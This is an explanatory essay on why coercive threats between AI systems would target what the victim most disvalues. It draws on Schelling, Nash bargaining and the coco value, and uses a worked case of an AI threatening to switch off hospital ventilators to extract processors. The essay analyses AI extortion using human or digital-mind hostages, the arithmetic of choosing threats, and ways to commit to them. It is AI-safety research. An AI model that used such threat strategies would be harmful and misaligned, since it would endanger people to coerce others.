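# Why coercive threats between AI systems aim at what their victims most disvalue

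## What a coercive threat is and why AI researchers worry about it

A coercive threat is an announcement that I will harm you, in a way I would not otherwise want to, unless you do what I demand. Robbers, kidnappers and governments make such threats, and strategists, economists and philosophers have studied them since the late 1950s. More recently, a small group of researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has begun studying them too. They worry that capable AI systems with different goals may use threats to bargain with one another, and that the surest way to pressure such a system may be to endanger the people it protects.

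Suppose one AI system runs the computers of a group of hospitals, and its designers built it to protect the patients. A second system, which works for another owner, needs more computing power for its own task and has found a way into the hospitals' ventilator controls. It threatens to switch the ventilators off unless the first system hands over a third of its processors by midnight. The second system's goals don't involve the patients. Switching off the ventilators would take some effort, expose it to retaliation and gain it no processors. The threat is useful only because it can influence the first system's choice.

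The second system is the threatener. The first is the victim, from whom the threatener demands a concession. The patients are hostages, meaning beings the victim cares about who would be harmed if the threatener carried out the threat, but who take no part in the bargaining. Most people would reasonably call the patients the victims, but an analysis of bargaining needs a separate word for the party that has to decide. The hospital system cares about the patients, in the sense that matters for a threat, if its choices depend on what happens to them, whether or not it feels anything.

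Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* outlines a similar case. An AI system controls important financial or economic resources, which gives other AI systems an incentive to extort it. If the targeted system also acts on inferred human preferences, Baumann wrote, the threat might be to violate those preferences in the most effective way, such as by killing people.

### Trades, warnings and brute force

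If the second system instead offered to analyse the hospitals' X-ray images in return for the processors, it would be proposing a trade. The hospital system could decline the trade and be no worse off than before, whereas a threat forces it to either give up the processors or risk the patients. Baumann calls trade positive-sum and threats negative-sum, but he expects it to be quite difficult to teach an AI system to tell them apart. Lawyers have had the same trouble with threats between people. A key employee may lawfully threaten to quit unless his wages go up, even when his employer is especially vulnerable. Ginsburg and Shechtman complained in *Blackmail* that the legal literature had no definition of blackmail that meaningfully separated it from this kind of hard bargaining.

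A warning also announces harm that will follow a refusal, but the speaker is reporting what it would then do anyway in its own interest. For example, the second system might run a laboratory service for the hospitals and say that without more processors it will have to drop the service, because it cannot run both the service and its own task. The hospital system may still give way, but it has much less reason than it would with a threat to wonder whether the second system will follow through.

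The second system could also break into the data centre and take the processors without sending a message. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, bases its account of coercion on this contrast between taking what you want and making someone give it to you. Brute force has to overcome an opponent's strength but doesn't depend on what the opponent wants, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. The power to hurt works only on someone who can feel pain or has something to lose, and using it gains nothing directly, but it can achieve a wider range of things. A blow can disable a man, but making him walk to jail requires a hold that hurts until he does. Similarly, an intruder can seize hardware, but if the hardware is useless without the hospital system's cooperation, the intruder can get that cooperation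 only through a threat or a trade.

Schelling wrote that "hostages represent the power to hurt in its purest form," and that a threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle. He was right in 1966, when unmanned vehicles had nothing to lose. But a threat to harm patients could work against an AI system designed to protect them, whether or not the system can feel anything.

Every threat includes a promise, often unspoken, not to carry it out if the victim complies. A victim that expects the harm either way has no reason to concede. So the threat works only if the hospital system believes both that the ventilators will stop if it refuses and that they will keep running if it complies.

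A threat can be meant either to make the victim do something (compellence), like the message about the processors, or to keep the victim from doing something (deterrence). The hospital system would be using deterrence if it warned that, after any tampering with the ventilators, it would cut the second system's owner off from every network it controls. Most people condemn blackmail and approve of at least some deterrence, but the strategic analyst Daniel Ellsberg treated both as coercion, the art of influencing another's choice by threats, in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the reprint of a March 1959 lecture.

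Whether a proposal counts as a threat depends on what would have happened without it, and this baseline can be hard to fix. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* presents it, a threat would leave its recipient worse off than the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and an offer would not. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber but might be an offer from a drug company. The baseline is ambiguous when what normally happens differs from what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual treatment, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick let the recipient's own preference decide between the two baselines, while the later theorist Alan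 Wertheimer always used a moral one. Another approach defines a threat by what the threatener would otherwise want to do, which depends on motive rather than on what is usual or right. This handles the likely AI cases well. A system that had interfered with ventilators for weeks and then offered to stop in return for a concession would still be making a threat, so long as it had no use for the interference except to extract the concession. But if the slave owner beats the slave for pleasure, his proposal is not a threat under this definition, even though the slave's choice is obviously coerced.

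### Credibility and commitment

Nozick also held that coercion occurs only if the victim gives in, so a threat that the victim defies is at most attempted coercion. Defied threats are the ones that matter for the patients, because the threatener must then choose between backing down and execution (carrying out the threatened act).

Ellsberg modeled the problem as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can then accept the answer or punish. Once the victim has resisted, punishing harms the threatener and can no longer win the concession. A victim that thinks one step ahead will see this, so threats are usually somewhat implausible from the start. A threat's credibility is how strongly the victim believes that the threatener will carry it out if refused. Ellsberg listed four ways to raise it. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses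 by backing down, or leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be. It can also appear irrational or, like Hitler, actually be irrational. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, called it a paradox of deterrence that the harm a threatener would suffer by carrying out its threat need not make a critical difference, provided the other side believes the threat.

The method AI researchers have focused on most is commitment, an arrangement that binds a party in advance to a later act, even one it would then rather not do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds that going back on a commitment must be impossible or carry a significant penalty. The paper's most dramatic example is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union developed to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders could no longer order one. The paper suggests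 that autonomous AI agents could themselves serve as commitment devices, and describes this as both useful and dangerous. An AI system might credibly bind itself to erase private information that someone had shown it, which no human can do. But a ransomware gang might also credibly bind itself to restore the data it had locked, giving its victims more reason to pay. The same ability could also help a party defend itself, by binding it in advance never to give in.

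### Malice, indifference and strategy

An AI system could cause human suffering for different reasons, some of which have nothing to do with people. In fiction, the motive is often malice, a wish for others to suffer for its own sake. AM, the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's 1967 story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, hates humanity and keeps the last five people alive to torment them. Much AI safety research has focused instead on indifference, where a system pursues an unrelated goal and harms people because they are in its way or because it uses up what they need to live. Such a system could kill any number of people, but it would have no particular reason to keep anyone in pain.

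A threatener chooses a harm for its effect on the victim's decision, so what it threatens depends on the victim's values rather than its own. If the victim regards prolonged suffering as worse than death, a threatener with no interest in suffering may still have a strategic reason to threaten it.

Brute force and coercion may inflict harm that looks the same from the outside. Schelling's example is Verdun, where the German army killed enormous numbers of French soldiers. This was brute force if the purpose was to remove French infantry as a military obstacle, and coercion if it was to make the loss of sons and husbands so unendurable that surrender would come as a relief. He conceded that real motives are often mixed and that much violence serves no plan, so a strategic explanation of an atrocity needs its own evidence.

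Malice is a poor basis for coercion. Schelling argued that if our opponent's pain were our greatest delight, the two sides would simply go on hurting each other. A bargain is possible when that pain gives the threatener little or no satisfaction compared with what the victim can do for it, and when conceding is less bad for the victim than the pain would be. AM's prisoners have nothing to gain by conceding, since AM wants the torment itself. The system in the hospital case meets Schelling's condition almost perfectly, because it would gain nothing from the patients' deaths but a great deal from processors. Evidence that an AI system bears nobody any ill will is therefore weak evidence that it would never threaten people.

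### From nuclear strategy to AI safety

The theory of coercive threats developed around nuclear weapons. Schelling published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, and in the preface to a later edition (Schelling 1980) he recalled hoping to help establish a field that people had called the theory of bargaining, of conflict or of strategy. By 1966 he was arguing that the United States could not conquer the Soviet Union in any ordinary sense or be sure of shielding itself, but that each side could hurt the other terribly, which left them to bargain in a dirty and extortionate way.

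Baumann applied the argument to AI in work that later writers date to 2017 and 2018. He was concerned with s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any before. An s-risk is agential if an agent causes the suffering on purpose, and Baumann counted threats among the important forms, whether they begin as extortion or as part of an escalating conflict. He proposed giving an AI a harmless extra goal for threats to target. This remedy depends on threateners choosing their targets based on what the victim most wants to prevent.

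*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, classes extortion and the execution of threats as failures of cooperation, alongside war. Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off, because the threatener uses resources to do the harm and may face retaliation or legal action. Clifton suggests that AI might be different because of its greater ability to make credible commitments, to modify itself or build a successor, and to model the other party. The losses from failed bargaining may also grow massively as the parties become more powerful. People equipped with narrow but powerful AI tools could fail in the same ways as independent AI systems.

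Hammond and colleagues included coercion in a general catalogue of risks from interactions among many AI agents. Their examples are milder than Baumann's. A threatener might reveal private information extracted by AI surveillance, or hack a system that works on someone's behalf and limit its resources. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the catalogue in February 2025, said that most of the dynamics the catalogue describes "have not yet emerged".

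### The claim and the evidence that bears on it

In its modest form, the argument holds that if two threats are equally credible and equally easy to make, the threatener does better with the one whose execution the victim would mind more. The strong form holds that threats work exactly when they aim at what the victim cares about most, so that any lesser threat will fail and any threat aimed there will succeed. Both of these claims are hard to reconcile with the older theory. On Schelling's condition, carrying out the threat only has to be worse for the victim than conceding, so a lesser threat can work. A driver who gives way at a junction, for example, may be protecting nothing dearer than his car. Ellsberg's point about implausibility means that a victim may disbelieve even a threat against what it values most, so such a threat can fail. The modest form avoids both objections, but how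 much it should worry anyone depends on whether the most terrible threats would in fact be as credible and as easy to make as lesser ones.

Researchers can use bargaining theory to work out which threat a rational threatener would choose under stated assumptions, but the theory can't establish that AI systems satisfy them. Clifton cautions that some systems may run on a tangle of heuristics that no utility function captures well. Human history provides evidence from threats with real stakes, but failed threats are overrepresented because a threat that succeeds doesn't have to be carried out. Denmark, for example, came through the Second World War virtually unharmed by European standards, which Schelling attributes to the Danes submitting to the threat of violence, so a count of atrocities would miss this case of coercion. In experiments with language models, researchers can vary the threatener's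 options and record which it takes, but the situations are artificial and later models may not resemble those tested. Incidents involving deployed AI agents avoid that artificiality, but in no known incident has an advanced AI system extorted another using human hostages. The hospital case therefore remains an inference from theory, human history and experiments.

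## How bargaining theory predicts what a threatener will threaten

Schelling wrote that to profit from a power to hurt, one needs to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him." One of his examples was Genghis Khan, who at first killed the people he defeated because he believed they could never be his friends. Later the Khan made captives march ahead of his army, including women, children, aged fathers and favourite sons, so that they would be the first to die if the enemy resisted. By keeping captives alive, he gained a hold over everyone who cared about them instead of just reducing the number of his enemies.

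The harm also has to matter to whoever makes the decision. During the early air raids of 1940, Churchill worried that Londoners might panic. Schelling observed that the bombs were pure violence to the people underneath them, but to the government they were a cause of inefficiency, because they disrupted transport and made people late for work. Fear of a few casualties would not change Churchill's decisions. Likewise, a threatener that wants something from an AI system has to find out what that system's choices depend on, which may differ from what frightens its owner.

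This advice helps a threatener find possible threats, but not choose between a terrible one that would leave the threatener much worse off if carried out and a milder one that would leave it only slightly worse off. The mathematician John Nash had already published a theory of how to make that choice. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier account of bargaining to situations in which the parties can threaten each other.

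### Bargaining with variable threats

In some negotiations, circumstances alone determine what happens if the talks fail. A buyer and a seller who can't agree on a price keep their money and their goods. Other negotiations have variable threats. As the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten define the term, each party can choose one of several ways of retaliating and commit itself to using it if there is no agreement (quoted in Kalai and Kalai, 2011, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*). The disagreement point, the outcome each side gets if bargaining fails, then depends on what the parties have threatened.

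Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, set out the simplest version of the theory. They assume transferable utility, which means that the parties can pay each other in something, such as money, that both value at the same rate. Each party starts by declaring a threat. Suppose that carrying out both threats would leave party 1 with u1 and party 2 with u2. The parties then cooperate to reach the largest joint payoff available, s, and share equally whatever they gain over the disagreement point. Party 1 ends up with

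u1 + (s − u1 − u2)/2 = (s + u1 − u2)/2

and party 2 with (s − u1 + u2)/2.

No threat changes s, so party 1 does best by maximizing the difference u1 − u2, and party 2 does best by minimizing it. Their interests are exactly opposed, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game. John von Neumann's minmax theorem shows that such a game has a value, here called d. Party 1 can make sure the difference is at least d, and party 2 can make sure it is at most d. The final payoffs are therefore (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2.

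Kalai and Kalai call this pair of payoffs the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, and illustrate it with two hot-dog sellers. Each seller must choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they want 100. The first seller makes $1 on each hot dog and the second makes $2, and if they choose the same place they split the customers. Together they earn the most, $240, when the first seller goes to the airport and the second goes to the beach. But the first seller would then make only $40. If she went to the beach as well, she would make $50 and he would make $100. So s is 240 and d is −50, which gives her $95 and him $145. They reach this split if he pays her $55 to stay at the airport.

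This is really a warning, because the first seller would go to the beach anyway if they failed to agree. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example of a true threat, with two players here called Ann and Ben. If Ann cooperates, Ben chooses between 1 for her and 5 for himself, or 2 for her and 4 for himself, and he takes the 5. Ann can also wreck the project, which leaves both of them with nothing. She wouldn't otherwise do this, because she would lose the 1 she gets by cooperating. But if she can commit to wrecking the project unless they agree, the difference between their payoffs at the disagreement point is zero, so they share the 6 equally and her payoff rises from 1 to 3.

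If Ann would lose an extra 1 by wrecking the project, her payoff falls to 2.5. If she would lose an extra 4, her payoff is back to 1 and the threat is worthless, because carrying it out would hurt her exactly as much as it hurts Ben. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017), the working paper that preceded the article, gives a case in which the threatener would lose 3 by carrying out the threat and the victim would lose 2, so the threatener gets no concession. Lloyd Shapley's older measure does award a concession in this case, because it ignores what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. Shapley acknowledged that this was a difficulty.

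### Three threats against the hospital system

Suppose the threatener in the hospital case has three options: jamming the hospitals' network, destroying their spare equipment, or switching off the ventilators. The hospital system is passive, meaning it has no threat to make in return. The two systems also have nothing to gain by working together, so whatever one receives the other gives up, and s is 0.

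If an act would reduce the threatener's utility by c and the victim's by L, the disagreement point is −c for the threatener and −L for the victim. The difference, d, is L − c, and the threatener's payoff is (L − c)/2. The following comparison of the options uses invented numbers.

| Threatened act | Cost to threatener (c) | Loss to victim (L) | L − c | Threatener's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam the network | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
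| Destroy the stores | 4 | 30 | 26 | 13 |
| Harm the patients | 2 | 80 | 78 | 39 |

In the last row, the two systems would lose 82 between them if the threatener carried out the threat. An agreement avoids that loss, and each side gains half of the amount, or 41. The threatener moves from −2 to 39, and the victim from −80 to −39.

The threatener chooses the patients, and its own cost would have to rise from 2 to 54 before the stores became an equally good target. But the ranking depends on the victim's disvalue, which is how bad an outcome is by the victim's own preferences. If the hospital system's disvalue for the patients' deaths were only 20, threatening them would yield 9, and the threatener would choose the stores. The calculation doesn't include the patients' own suffering. An efficient agreement in this theory is efficient for the two bargainers and may leave everyone else worse off.

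The equal split is the most arbitrary part of the theory, but the ranking doesn't depend much on it. If the threatener gets only a tenth of what an agreement saves, threatening the patients brings it 6.2, while the other two threats bring it slightly less than zero. At the other extreme, a threatener that could make a final take-it-or-leave-it demand would get the victim's whole loss. What the threatener itself would lose by carrying out the threat wouldn't affect what it gets, so it would threaten whatever the victim disvalued most.

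A victim's ability to retaliate can reduce what a threatener gains without pushing it towards a milder threat. Suppose the hospital system can cut off the other owner's networks, and that doing so would make the hospital system lose 10 and the threatener lose 60. This lowers d by 50 whichever act the threatener has chosen. Threatening the patients is now worth 14 to the threatener instead of 39, but if it had chosen the stores it would have to pay 12, and if it had chosen jamming it would have to pay 23. The patients are still its best target, and are now the only one that leaves it ahead. A breakdown would also be worse, with the two systems losing a total of 152 instead of 82. Schelling pointed out that opposing strengths may cancel each other while pain and grief do not. In Nash's theory, the threats partly cancel when the parties divide the gains, but both sides suffer the full harm if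 the talks fail.

### Choosing as a malicious agent would

Now suppose the threatener is malicious and values each unit of the victim's loss as much as a unit of its own gain. If it carried out one of the three threatened acts without making any demand, it would score L − c, which is 4, 26 or 78. The strategic threatener ranks its threats by the same quantity, although it is indifferent to what happens to the hospital system or the patients. Someone who saw only the message about the ventilators couldn't tell which kind of threatener had sent it.

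The strategic threatener and the malicious one differ in how they rank carrying out the threat. The strategic threatener gets 39 from a deal, 0 from walking away and −2 from carrying out the threat, so carrying it out is its worst outcome. The malicious threatener gets 78 from carrying it out. A deal in which the victim hands over 39 is also worth 78 to the malicious threatener, which counts both its own gain of 39 and the victim's loss of 39, so it has no reason to prefer the deal. If the victim offered 38, the deal would be worth only 76, and the malicious threatener would rather harm the patients.

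The match is exact only when malice has this particular strength and the parties split the savings equally. A mildly malicious system that valued the victim's loss at a hundredth of an equal gain of its own would lose by doing any of the three things unprompted, so it would leave the hospitals alone. The strategic system has no malice but still threatens the patients.

### The incentive to invent worse threats

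The pseudonymous writer Diffractor considers this a serious defect in the theory. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor argues that the coco value gives acceptable results for competing hot-dog sellers, but in richer settings rewards everyone for inventing "increasingly nasty ways to hurt their foes." Anyone who acquired the Cruciatus curse, the torture spell in the Harry Potter novels, would collect money from everyone else without ever casting it. If using the curse costs its owner nothing (c = 0) and the victim would pay $1,000 to avoid it (L = $1,000), the formula (L − c)/2 awards the owner $500.

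Kalai and Kalai proved that the coco value is the only rule that satisfies six reasonable-looking axioms, so anyone who dislikes the result has to reject at least one of them. Diffractor would reject the axiom that having more options never makes a party worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If your car was built without a steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. If it has one, the opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time, so the extra option leaves you worse off. Similarly, you might pay a great deal to someone whom bad luck had locked into casting the curse unless paid, but it doesn't follow that you should pay someone who could have done something else.

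Diffractor's suggestion is to base the disagreement point on what each party would actually want to do if the talks failed, given what the other was doing. Since the threatener in the hospital case would then do nothing, the disagreement point is zero for both sides and all three threats are worth nothing. The proposal is incomplete, as Diffractor says. There are usually many fallback points of this kind, and with more than two parties it isn't clear how to define them. (Diffractor's later ROSE value is another attempt to reward threats less.)

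A commenter on the post was uneasy with the idea that extreme threats lack credibility because nobody would want to carry them out. A party that can choose its whole policy in advance may choose a harsh response to refusal because that policy gets better results. The commenter also noted that Diffractor's rule would give parties a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining, so that they would want to carry out the harsh response, but didn't think this was a very strong objection, since parties may have reasons to misrepresent or alter their preferences under any of these rules. This incentive would matter more for AI systems than for people if AI systems can rewrite their own goals.

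One can also defend the coco value by saying that its ugliest results come from leaving out empathy and existing norms. If a threatener cares about the people it might harm, their suffering is also a loss to the threatener. In the hospital case, a threatener that minded the patients' deaths half as much as the hospital system does would itself lose 42 by carrying out the threat, and its gain would fall from 39 to 19. It would still threaten the patients, and would switch to the stores only if its concern reached about two thirds of the hospital system's. People and firms also already live under laws and understandings that forbid threats like these, and they lose a lot by breaking them. A scenario in which everybody threatens everybody else with torture assumes that all of those agreements have collapsed.

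This seems right about most dealings between people. But both considerations work by making the threat worse for the threatener. They therefore protect the patients only if the threatener has some sympathy for them or something to lose by breaking the rules, and an AI system might have neither.

### Where the strong claim fails

Nash's theory supports a looser link between disvalue and the choice of threat than the strong form of the argument, on which threats work exactly when they aim at what the victim cares about most. Suppose there is also a heavily guarded intensive-care ward, and the hospital system would disvalue its loss at 90. If attacking the ward would leave the threatener 60 worse off, threatening it would yield only 15, much less than threatening the other patients and barely more than threatening the stores.

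A threat that would hurt many parties at once can give the threatener leverage even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener as much as each of them. In their working paper, Kohlberg and Neyman consider a group in which every member receives 1 if one particular member approves, and nothing otherwise. In a group of two, the approver would lose as much as the other member by refusing, and so has no leverage. In a group of three, the approver would still lose as much as each of the others, but the approver's position is worth about 1.33 and theirs about 0.83 each. In a very large group, the approver's position is worth a quarter of everything the group produces.

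Fines and backups make the power to withhold approval less valuable. If refusing without a good reason brings an expected punishment equal to half of the lost output, the approver's share drops from a quarter to about a sixteenth. Two people who must both approve can take 42 per cent between them, but only about 8.5 per cent if either one's approval is enough. For the same reason, a hospital with two independent ways of keeping its ventilators running should be harder to threaten, provided no single intruder can disable both.

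Credibility also matters, but Nash's theory leaves it out by assuming that commitments bind. A victim that is unsure whether the threatener would carry out a threat will discount the threatened loss. If the hospital system thinks there is a one in ten chance that refusing would lead to the patients' deaths, it should give up at most 8 to prevent them. If it is certain that refusing would mean losing the stores, it should give up as much as 30 to keep them. With these numbers, the threat to the patients has to be at least three eighths as believable as the threat to the stores to extract as much. Whether the worst threats are much less believable than others depends on the threatener's means of commitment, which the theory doesn't model.

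A smaller threat may also be enough. In the formula, a worse threat always gains the threatener more, because the victim can always give up more. But suppose the threatener wants only the third of the processors it asked for, and the hospital system would lose 10 by giving them up. Jamming the network won't work, because the victim would rather lose 5. The other two threats both work, so the threatener gains nothing by choosing the worse one.

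If the threatener were certain to get its way, it wouldn't care which of the two threats it made, since it would never have to carry either out. In practice threats can fail because the victim is defiant or misunderstands, or because something goes off by accident. A careful threatener will therefore prefer the threat that would harm it less to carry out. In the hospital case, it would lose 2 by switching off the ventilators and 4 by destroying the stores, so it would prefer to threaten the ventilators. The same reasoning is the usual argument for keeping threats small, and it is a good argument between nuclear powers, where the largest threats are also the most dangerous to the country making them. But it favors small threats only if inflicting greater harm also does more harm to the threatener, which may not be true for an AI system with access to badly secured medical equipment.

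### Leaving something to chance

A threatener whose only weapon is far too large for its demand can also scale down the threat by threatening a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. Schelling describes this method in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance," a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. The threatener sets up a situation in which refusal creates a risk that it doesn't fully control. Such a threat may also be easier to believe. Hardly anyone would deliberately start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, but a government might well take a step that made one slightly more likely.

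In the hospital case, the threatener might install a program that, after a refusal, has a one in three chance of switching off the ventilators. The hospital system's expected loss is then about 27 and the threatener's is about 0.7. The difference is 26, the same as for a threat to destroy the stores with certainty, so the threatener gets 13 from either threat. The hospital system would lose 10 by giving up the processors, so the threatener needs a risk only slightly greater than one in eight to get them.

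Even when a smaller threat would suffice, patients may still be in danger, because the threatener can keep them as its target and reduce the odds of harm instead of choosing a lesser harm. If eight victims refused threats that each carried a one in eight risk, the chance that at least one group of patients would die would be about two in three. These calculations treat a one in eight chance of losing 80 as equivalent to a certain loss of 10. A system whose designers had told it never to accept any avoidable risk to a patient would give in at much smaller odds, which would make it an easier target.

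### The corrected claim and what it assumes

Bargaining theory predicts that, among the harms it can commit to carrying out, a threatener gains most from threatening the one for which the victim's expected loss exceeds the threatener's by the most. A larger gap stops helping the threatener once the victim has nothing more to give that it wants. The harm with the largest gap is often the one the victim disvalues most, but it doesn't have to be.

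Even this is a prediction only under certain conditions. Kalai and Kalai present the coco value mainly as a rule for an arbitrator, or for parties who want to settle a dispute by themselves, and say they don't attempt a descriptive interpretation of it. They point out that when players can make binding commitments and payments, a game usually has a great many equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side could improve on by changing its own strategy alone. The coco value picks out one of these as a natural outcome to agree on, but real bargainers might reach a different one.

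The formula also assumes that the parties know each other's preferences. Kalai and Kalai extend their theory to private information, but only to information that everybody can check afterwards, such as a weather forecast. They exclude the satisfaction someone gets from owning a work of art, because it may stay private forever, and they call this a severe restriction on how widely the value applies. How much an AI system minds a patient's death may likewise stay private, unless others can inspect the system's code or training. A threatener that is unsure of this may choose the wrong target or demand too much, and be refused.

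The parties must also be able to bind themselves, both to the payment and to the threat. Kohlberg and Neyman note that an analysis of pure competition would dismiss Ann's threat to wreck the project as not credible, and would leave her with 1. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, offer what they call an arguably more solid foundation for Nash's solution. They also apply similar reasoning to players who interact over an unlimited period and can make contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off setting. This makes the theory more plausible for AI systems that deal with each other repeatedly. When two systems meet only once, the theory still depends on whether the threatener has some way to commit itself to carrying out the threat.

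Finally, the arithmetic works only if utility is transferable, meaning that the patients' lives and the processors can be measured on a single scale and the hospital system can always hand over as much as the formula requires. Nash's more general theory doesn't need this assumption, but without it no simple formula ranks the threats. We can still compare some of them. If one act is worse for the victim than another, less harmful to the threatener and no less believable, it is the better threat on any scale. So if both threats are equally believable, harming the patients is a better threat than destroying the stores. Jamming the network is less harmful to the threatener than harming the patients, so to compare those two we would have to know how much the extra leverage is worth to the threatener.

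## Why people can become hostages in disputes between AI systems

The patients are the threatener's best target in the hospital case only because the hospital system's designers built it to protect them. Suppose a different system runs the same computers. Its only job is to keep the hospitals' stores of spare equipment intact, and nothing that happens to the patients affects its choices. The threatener and its access to the ventilators are unchanged. If it destroyed the stores, it would still lose 4 and the victim would lose 30, so under the earlier formula that threat is worth 13. If it switched off the ventilators, it would lose 2 and the victim would lose nothing, so that threat is worse than making no threat at all. The threatener will therefore threaten the stores instead of the patients.

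A little concern for the patients wouldn't change this. The two threats are equally good for the threatener when the supply system disvalues the patients' deaths at 28, and above that figure the threatener targets the patients instead. The switch comes entirely from the supply system's greater concern for the patients, since the threatener is no crueller than before and the patients have done nothing to attract its attention.

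*Saving Toby*, a 2006 law review comment by Sachs, borrows an example from Grant Lamond that shows the same thing between neighbours. A man commits himself to mowing his lawn early on Sunday because his neighbours hate the noise and he hopes they will pay him to stop. His plan fails as soon as they start to like the noise.

### The cost of caring about people

Much AI safety research aims to make AI systems care about what people care about. One approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's preferences from their behavior. Baumann expected opponents to threaten such a system with the most effective violations of human preferences they could carry out.

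A system that had inferred people's preferences accurately would know that many of them would rather die than spend months in agony. So the more faithfully a system holds human values, the more closely the worst threat against it resembles the worst thing that can happen to a person. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had a related worry when he argued for keeping AI designs far from any that could produce fates worse than death.)

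This is a disadvantage of giving AI systems human values, but a poor argument against doing so. The supply system gives nobody a reason to threaten patients, but it would also let a ventilator fail rather than use up a spare part to repair it. Patients would face that danger every day, but would face extortion only when someone with access to the ventilators wanted something.

The supply system's indifference to the patients may not protect them from extortion. The threatener could write to the hospitals' directors, who care about the patients and can order the system to hand over the processors. The patients would be useless as hostages only if everyone able to make the concession were indifferent to them.

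Baumann also points out that a threatener acts on its beliefs about what the victim values, and those beliefs may be wrong. If the hospitals had advertised the supply system as devoted to patient care, the threatener might threaten the ventilators, and the system would refuse because it would not count the patients' deaths as a loss. The threatener would then have to back down or kill people without gaining anything. A system that secretly protected the patients would attract fewer threats against them, but a hospital can hardly hide that it wants its patients to live.

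Several parties may care about the same hostage. Baumann imagines a woman whose relatives also don't want her to die, so a threat to kill her pressures the whole family. A single threat to the ventilators could pressure the hospital system, the directors, the health ministry and the patients' families, while a threat to the spare equipment would worry far fewer people.

### What makes a good hostage

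Economists have studied hostages mainly as a way to make promises believable. Parisi's *The Language of Law and Economics* (2017) summarises Oliver Williamson's 1983 account, in which a hostage is valuable to the party that gives it but worth little or nothing to the party that takes it. Collateral, such as the house that secures a loan, is generally worth about the same to both. Williamson gives the example of a king under siege who must give up one of his two daughters and chooses the uglier one, because his enemies will be less tempted to run off with her.

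Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* explains the logic with the example of a man who is buying rice and leaves his son with the seller. If he left money instead, the seller might keep it and break the deal. The seller gains nothing by keeping the son, but the father has an extra reason to accept the rice and pay for it, which is to get him back.

In both examples, the giver hands over the hostage to support an agreement. A threatener takes hostages without consent, but it benefits from the same two properties. The victim will concede a lot because it values the hostage highly, and it can believe that conceding will work because the threatener has no other use for the hostage. The patients fit this description well, because once the threatener has the processors, it has no reason to switch off the ventilators. The spare equipment is more like collateral. If the threatener could use it, the hospital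 system would have to wonder whether the threatener would take it even after receiving the processors.

A hostage with no other use may be worth keeping for a further demand. In 2005 the owner of a rabbit called Toby announced on a website that he would have the animal slaughtered and eat it unless readers sent him $50,000 by 30 June. He wrote that Toby was his friend and he didn't want to eat him, so the threat's only purpose was to get money from people who didn't want the rabbit killed. By early May he claimed to have raised more than $28,000. He apparently spared Toby at the deadline, but then demanded that people buy 100,000 copies of his book by November 2006.

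This is weak evidence that such threats work. As Sachs notes, some people thought the project was a hoax. Snopes, a fact-checking site, reports that the displayed total rose periodically to make it look as if people were donating. But the case shows how a threatener can choose a hostage entirely for its value to others. A similar site demanded 1,000,000 euros for a rabbit called Bernd.

The threatener also has to work out how much the hostage matters to the victim, which Parisi notes can be difficult because some hostages have no market price. Friedman discusses John Marshal, a minor baron who held Newbury Castle against King Stephen in England's twelfth-century civil war. In the traditional account, John gave Stephen his young son William as a hostage for a truce and then broke it. When Stephen threatened to hang the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge better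 sons. Stephen couldn't tell whether John meant it, and he spared William.

An AI system might find it harder to bluff like this. Baumann suggests that a threatener may one day be able to run faithful simulations of the other party. A threatener with a copy of the hospital system could test various threats and see how much the copy would give up in response to each.

### Hostages that a threatener could create

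To use patients as hostages, the threatener needs access to a hospital. If computer programs can be conscious, it could instead create hostages on its own hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term mind crime for a related problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Arbital's *Mindcrime* defines it as moral harm within an AI's own cognitive processes, such as the suffering of trillions of conscious beings inside the AI. This could happen by accident if the best way to predict people's behavior is to model them in so much detail that the models are themselves people. Bostrom also considered a deliberate version, in which a superintelligence blackmails someone in the outside world by threatening to mistreat conscious simulations.

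Digital minds could reduce the resources a threat requires and make it worse for the victim. Carl Shulman and Bostrom stress in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a few digital minds could become an enormous population well within a human lifetime. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, raises the possibility that a digital mind could experience many lifetimes in a few hours because electronic circuits are so fast. It quotes the philosophers Saad and Bradley, who suggest that digital suffering could quickly exceed all the suffering in the history of life on Earth. The post *digital minds must be protected from torture* argues that people could also design such minds to suffer more intensely than any biological organism can. Its author is unsure, however, how a computer's speed would relate to the speed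 of a mind running on it.

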